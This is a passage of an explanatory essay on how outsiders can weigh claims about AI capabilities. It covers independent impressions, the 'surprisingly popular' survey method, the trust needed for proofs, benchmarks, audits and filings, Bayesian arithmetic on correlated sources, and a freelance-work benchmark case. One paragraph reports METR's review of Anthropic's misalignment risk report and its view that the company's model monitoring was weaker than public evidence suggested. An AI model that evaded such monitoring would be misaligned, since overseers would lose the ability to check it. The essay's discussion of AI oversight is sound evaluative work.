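The remedy is to keep two numbers. Lewis calls the first "credence by my lights", what a person would think without knowing anyone else's opinion, and the second "credence all things considered", what they think after taking those opinions into account. Beatrice should tell Charlie that her own estimate is 40% but that she is acting on 60%. Others call the first number an independent impression. *Independent impression*, an encyclopaedia entry, traces the idea to a blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who complained that there was no accepted term for what people thought before they took account of everyone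 else's opinions.

*EA Concepts*, a draft reference article for the effective altruism movement, describes two equally good weather forecasters. Aaron thinks the chance of rain is 60% and says so. Max, who had thought 80%, averages the two and replies with 70%. Aaron then averages 60% and 70% and ends up at 65%, which gives his own opinion too much weight because Max's 70% already included it. If Max had said 80%, both would have reached 70%.

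In the cascade model, Bank C could have kept its evidence visible by buying the accounting system but announcing that its own trial had gone badly. A ministry could do the same by publishing its engineers' estimate beside the one its policy is based on.

The boundary between the two numbers is blurry. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopaedia was his impression or his belief. The habit is also rare, even among people who agree with it, according to a reader of *EA Concepts*. Institutions have less reason to adopt it than individuals do, because a bank that announces a failed trial of a product it has just bought will have to explain itself to its shareholders.

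### Finding out what the majority doesn't know

A survey can recover some of this lost information if it asks people an extra question. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city. The minority who said no probably knew the capital is Harrisburg. A majority vote gives the wrong answer, and weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because the two groups were about equally confident.

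Prelec and colleagues also asked people to predict how others would vote. Those who said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Here it picked no, which is correct.

The paper's idealised example shows why the votes alone aren't enough. In both columns below, people reason perfectly and two-thirds vote yes. The columns differ only in what everyone knows about how people would vote if the answer were yes and if it were no.

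| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and the confidence are identical across the questions, so nobody could use them to tell the questions apart. In the Philadelphia column, people know that 95% would vote yes if the answer were yes and 67% if it were no. Their predictions fall between those two figures, so an actual vote of 67% is lower than expected, which suggests that the answer is no.

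Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the surprisingly popular method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. When art professionals were shown a work worth $100,000, each had on average a 30% chance of realising that it was worth more than $30,000, and a majority realised it only 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method classified a work as expensive when only about a quarter of the professionals did.

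Something similar could work for AI. A survey could ask accountants whether a model can keep a company's books unsupervised, and what share of other accountants will say yes. If 60% say yes but the average prediction was 80%, the answer may well be no, perhaps because those who have tried the model know about a fault that the rest haven't heard of. The opposite could also happen, with more accountants reporting success than predicted.

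The method can't supply evidence that nobody in the survey has, so it would reveal nothing about a model that only its developer has used. Prelec and colleagues also warn that people may give dishonest predictions to help the answer they favour, which seems likely when so many have money or a reputation at stake.

### How much trust does each kind of evidence need?

Even someone who prefers evidence to opinions has to take some things on trust, but a computer-checked proof requires the least trust. Its author writes the argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Kelly's mathematician could have settled the quarrel with colleagues this way. In September 2026, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce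 infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Readers can accept that result whatever they think of OpenAI, as long as they trust the checking program and someone's word that the formal statement matches the English one.

But the check covers only the theorem. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague at Anthropic, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. A checking program can't settle that dispute. A proof also doesn't show how often the model failed. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, but had given the model about 4,000. That is a success rate of about 9%, and OpenAI is the only source for the 4,000 figure.

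Relying on an outside benchmark takes more trust, because readers must assume that the tasks are a fair sample of the work, that they didn't leak into the model's training data, and that whoever ran the test reported the results honestly. If a company runs someone else's benchmark on its own model, only the tasks are independent of the company.

Auditors with inside access can report on things that no public test would show, but readers usually can't check what the auditors saw. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that this claim was one part of a 186-page report that also covered automated research and chemical and biological weapons. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause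 such harm, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's partial agreement is some evidence because METR has disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR had access to unpublished material and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. However, Anthropic decided what METR could see, and outsiders can't judge the withheld examples.

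A securities filing comes from the company itself, but executives who mislead investors in one risk lawsuits and prosecution. That makes Anthropic's November 2026 filing good evidence of its revenue. The filing also disclosed an operating loss, which a press release might have left out. Filings are much weaker evidence about models, because revenue shows that customers are paying but not which tasks the model does well for them.

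An ordinary company statement carries less legal risk, so readers have to take more of it on trust, especially if it is vague. Anthropic's figure that AI leads 26% of its research and development work is more informative than a promise of transformative progress, but outsiders can't see how the company counted. Statements deserve more weight when others could show them to be false, as with the hashes of unpublished software flaws that Anthropic released with Mythos Preview, or when the company was reluctant to make them.

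Outsiders have to take the most on trust when a finding is secret. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they announced no pause, but said that they had restricted access to the findings and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

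The NSA employs people who could judge such a finding, so its reported request is better evidence than alarm from an agency that had only read the news. But it would probably make the same request even if it thought there was only a modest chance the weaknesses were serious, because it would lose little from a pause. The companies could offer better evidence without revealing their method. If a weakness let them read messages encrypted in a certain way, an outside cryptographer could encrypt a secret sentence that way and ask them to decrypt it.

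This order reflects how much trust each kind of evidence requires, not how relevant it is. An indisputable proof about fluid flow is barely relevant to whether a model can keep accounts. A friend's honest report of trying the model on last month's invoices may be more useful, though it requires much more trust.

### A procedure

An outsider who wants to judge a capability claim can take these steps:

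1. **State the claim precisely.** Name the system, the task, the standard of success and the date. "AI can do accounting" could mean anything from adding up receipts to signing off a bank's annual accounts.
2. **Trace who tested it.** Follow each report back until it reaches someone who ran the model, and count the reports that lead to the same test as one.
3. **Ask what the same institutions would do if the claim were false.** If they would have bought, invested or legislated anyway, their actions add little.
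4. **Look for direct evidence.** Even a small trial may tell you more than a large consensus.
5. **Write down what would change your mind**, before the next result comes out. Otherwise it is easy to explain away whatever happens.

The arithmetic matters most in the second and third steps. Suppose an onlooker gives a 30% probability, or odds of 3 to 7, to the claim that a model can keep a company's books unsupervised. Fifty institutions then act as if the claim were true, and the onlooker judges that each action, taken alone, has a likelihood ratio of 1.5.

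If the fifty organisations' purchases were independent evidence, the onlooker would multiply the odds that the claim was true by 1.5 fifty times, which is a factor of about 640 million. The chance that the claim was false would then be about one in 270 million. Fifty organisations buying software does not justify that much confidence.

The formula for correlated sources suggests that fifty opinions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. The formula was designed for averaging numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide here, but it is much closer to the truth than treating all fifty as independent. Two opinions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiply the odds by 2.25, from 3:7 to 6.75:7, a probability of about 49%.

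Even that is too high if the institutions would act on a claim they thought improbable. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing this pattern of purchases if the claim was true, and a 75% chance if it was false. The likelihood ratio for the whole group is then 1.2. The odds become 3.6 to 7, so the agreement of fifty institutions raises the onlooker's estimate from 30% to about 34%.

Suppose someone then runs the model on a real company's books and publishes the result. A model that could do the job would pass this test 80% of the time, and one that couldn't would pass 10% of the time, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 8.

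| What the onlooker knows | Multiply the odds by | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 30% |
| Fifty institutions acted, treated as independent | 640 million | over 99.9999% |
| The same fifty, treated as two sources | 2.25 | 49% |
| The same fifty, allowing for low thresholds | 1.2 | 34% |
| That 34%, and then a passed test | 8 | 80% |
| That 34%, and then a failed test | 0.22 | 10% |

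These inputs are all illustrative, and someone who started at 10% instead of 30% would end up at about 52% after the passed test. The comparison between the institutions and the test is more reliable. An onlooker who ignored the fifty institutions and looked only at the passed test would have reached 77% instead of 80%.

### Can AI do most freelance projects?

Readers can try the procedure on the claim that AI can do most freelance remote projects as well as human professionals, which matters to many people who work from home. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) introduced a directly relevant benchmark of the same name in October 2025. AI agents attempt real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and the benchmark measures how often reviewers judge the agent's work to be at least as good as the professional's.

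The precise claim is that an AI system on sale today would succeed on more than half of such projects. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort in November 2026, so the claim is not yet true.

The 41.3% comes from Anthropic's own announcement of the model, so a reader has to trust the company as well as the benchmark. But Anthropic had no reason to understate the score, so any bias would mean that the true score is lower and the claim is even further from true. In the same announcement, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both score about 21%, so a statement about what "AI" can do depends heavily on which model the speaker means.

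Clients' behaviour is a poor guide to how capable AI is. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, while an AI attempt costs $20 and checking the result costs another $30. If the attempt fails, the client hires the freelancer. Trying the AI first saves money on average if it has more than a 10% chance of success, because the client risks $50 to save $500. Every client could therefore reasonably start with AI even if it failed at most projects, and someone who saw them all do so would learn only that they put its chances above 10%.

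Clients can run their own trials, but small ones can mislead. If a model succeeds on 41.3% of projects, about 19% of clients who try it on ten projects would see it succeed on six or more. Those clients might also be the most likely to write about it.

The score is rising steeply. At its average rate since October 2025, it would pass 50% in about early February 2027. Test scores usually climb slowly, then fast, then slowly again, and a curve of that shape fitted to the same two scores passes 50% in mid-December 2026. However, both estimates rely on only two scores, and the projects that models still fail may be harder than those they can already complete.

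If the benchmark's researchers measured a score above 50% on projects too new to be in any training data, that should persuade a doubter that the claim had become true for this kind of work. If the best models did much worse on new projects than on the original ones, a believer should accept that the present scores are too high. Even if a model passed 50%, clients would still have to check its work to find the projects it had failed.
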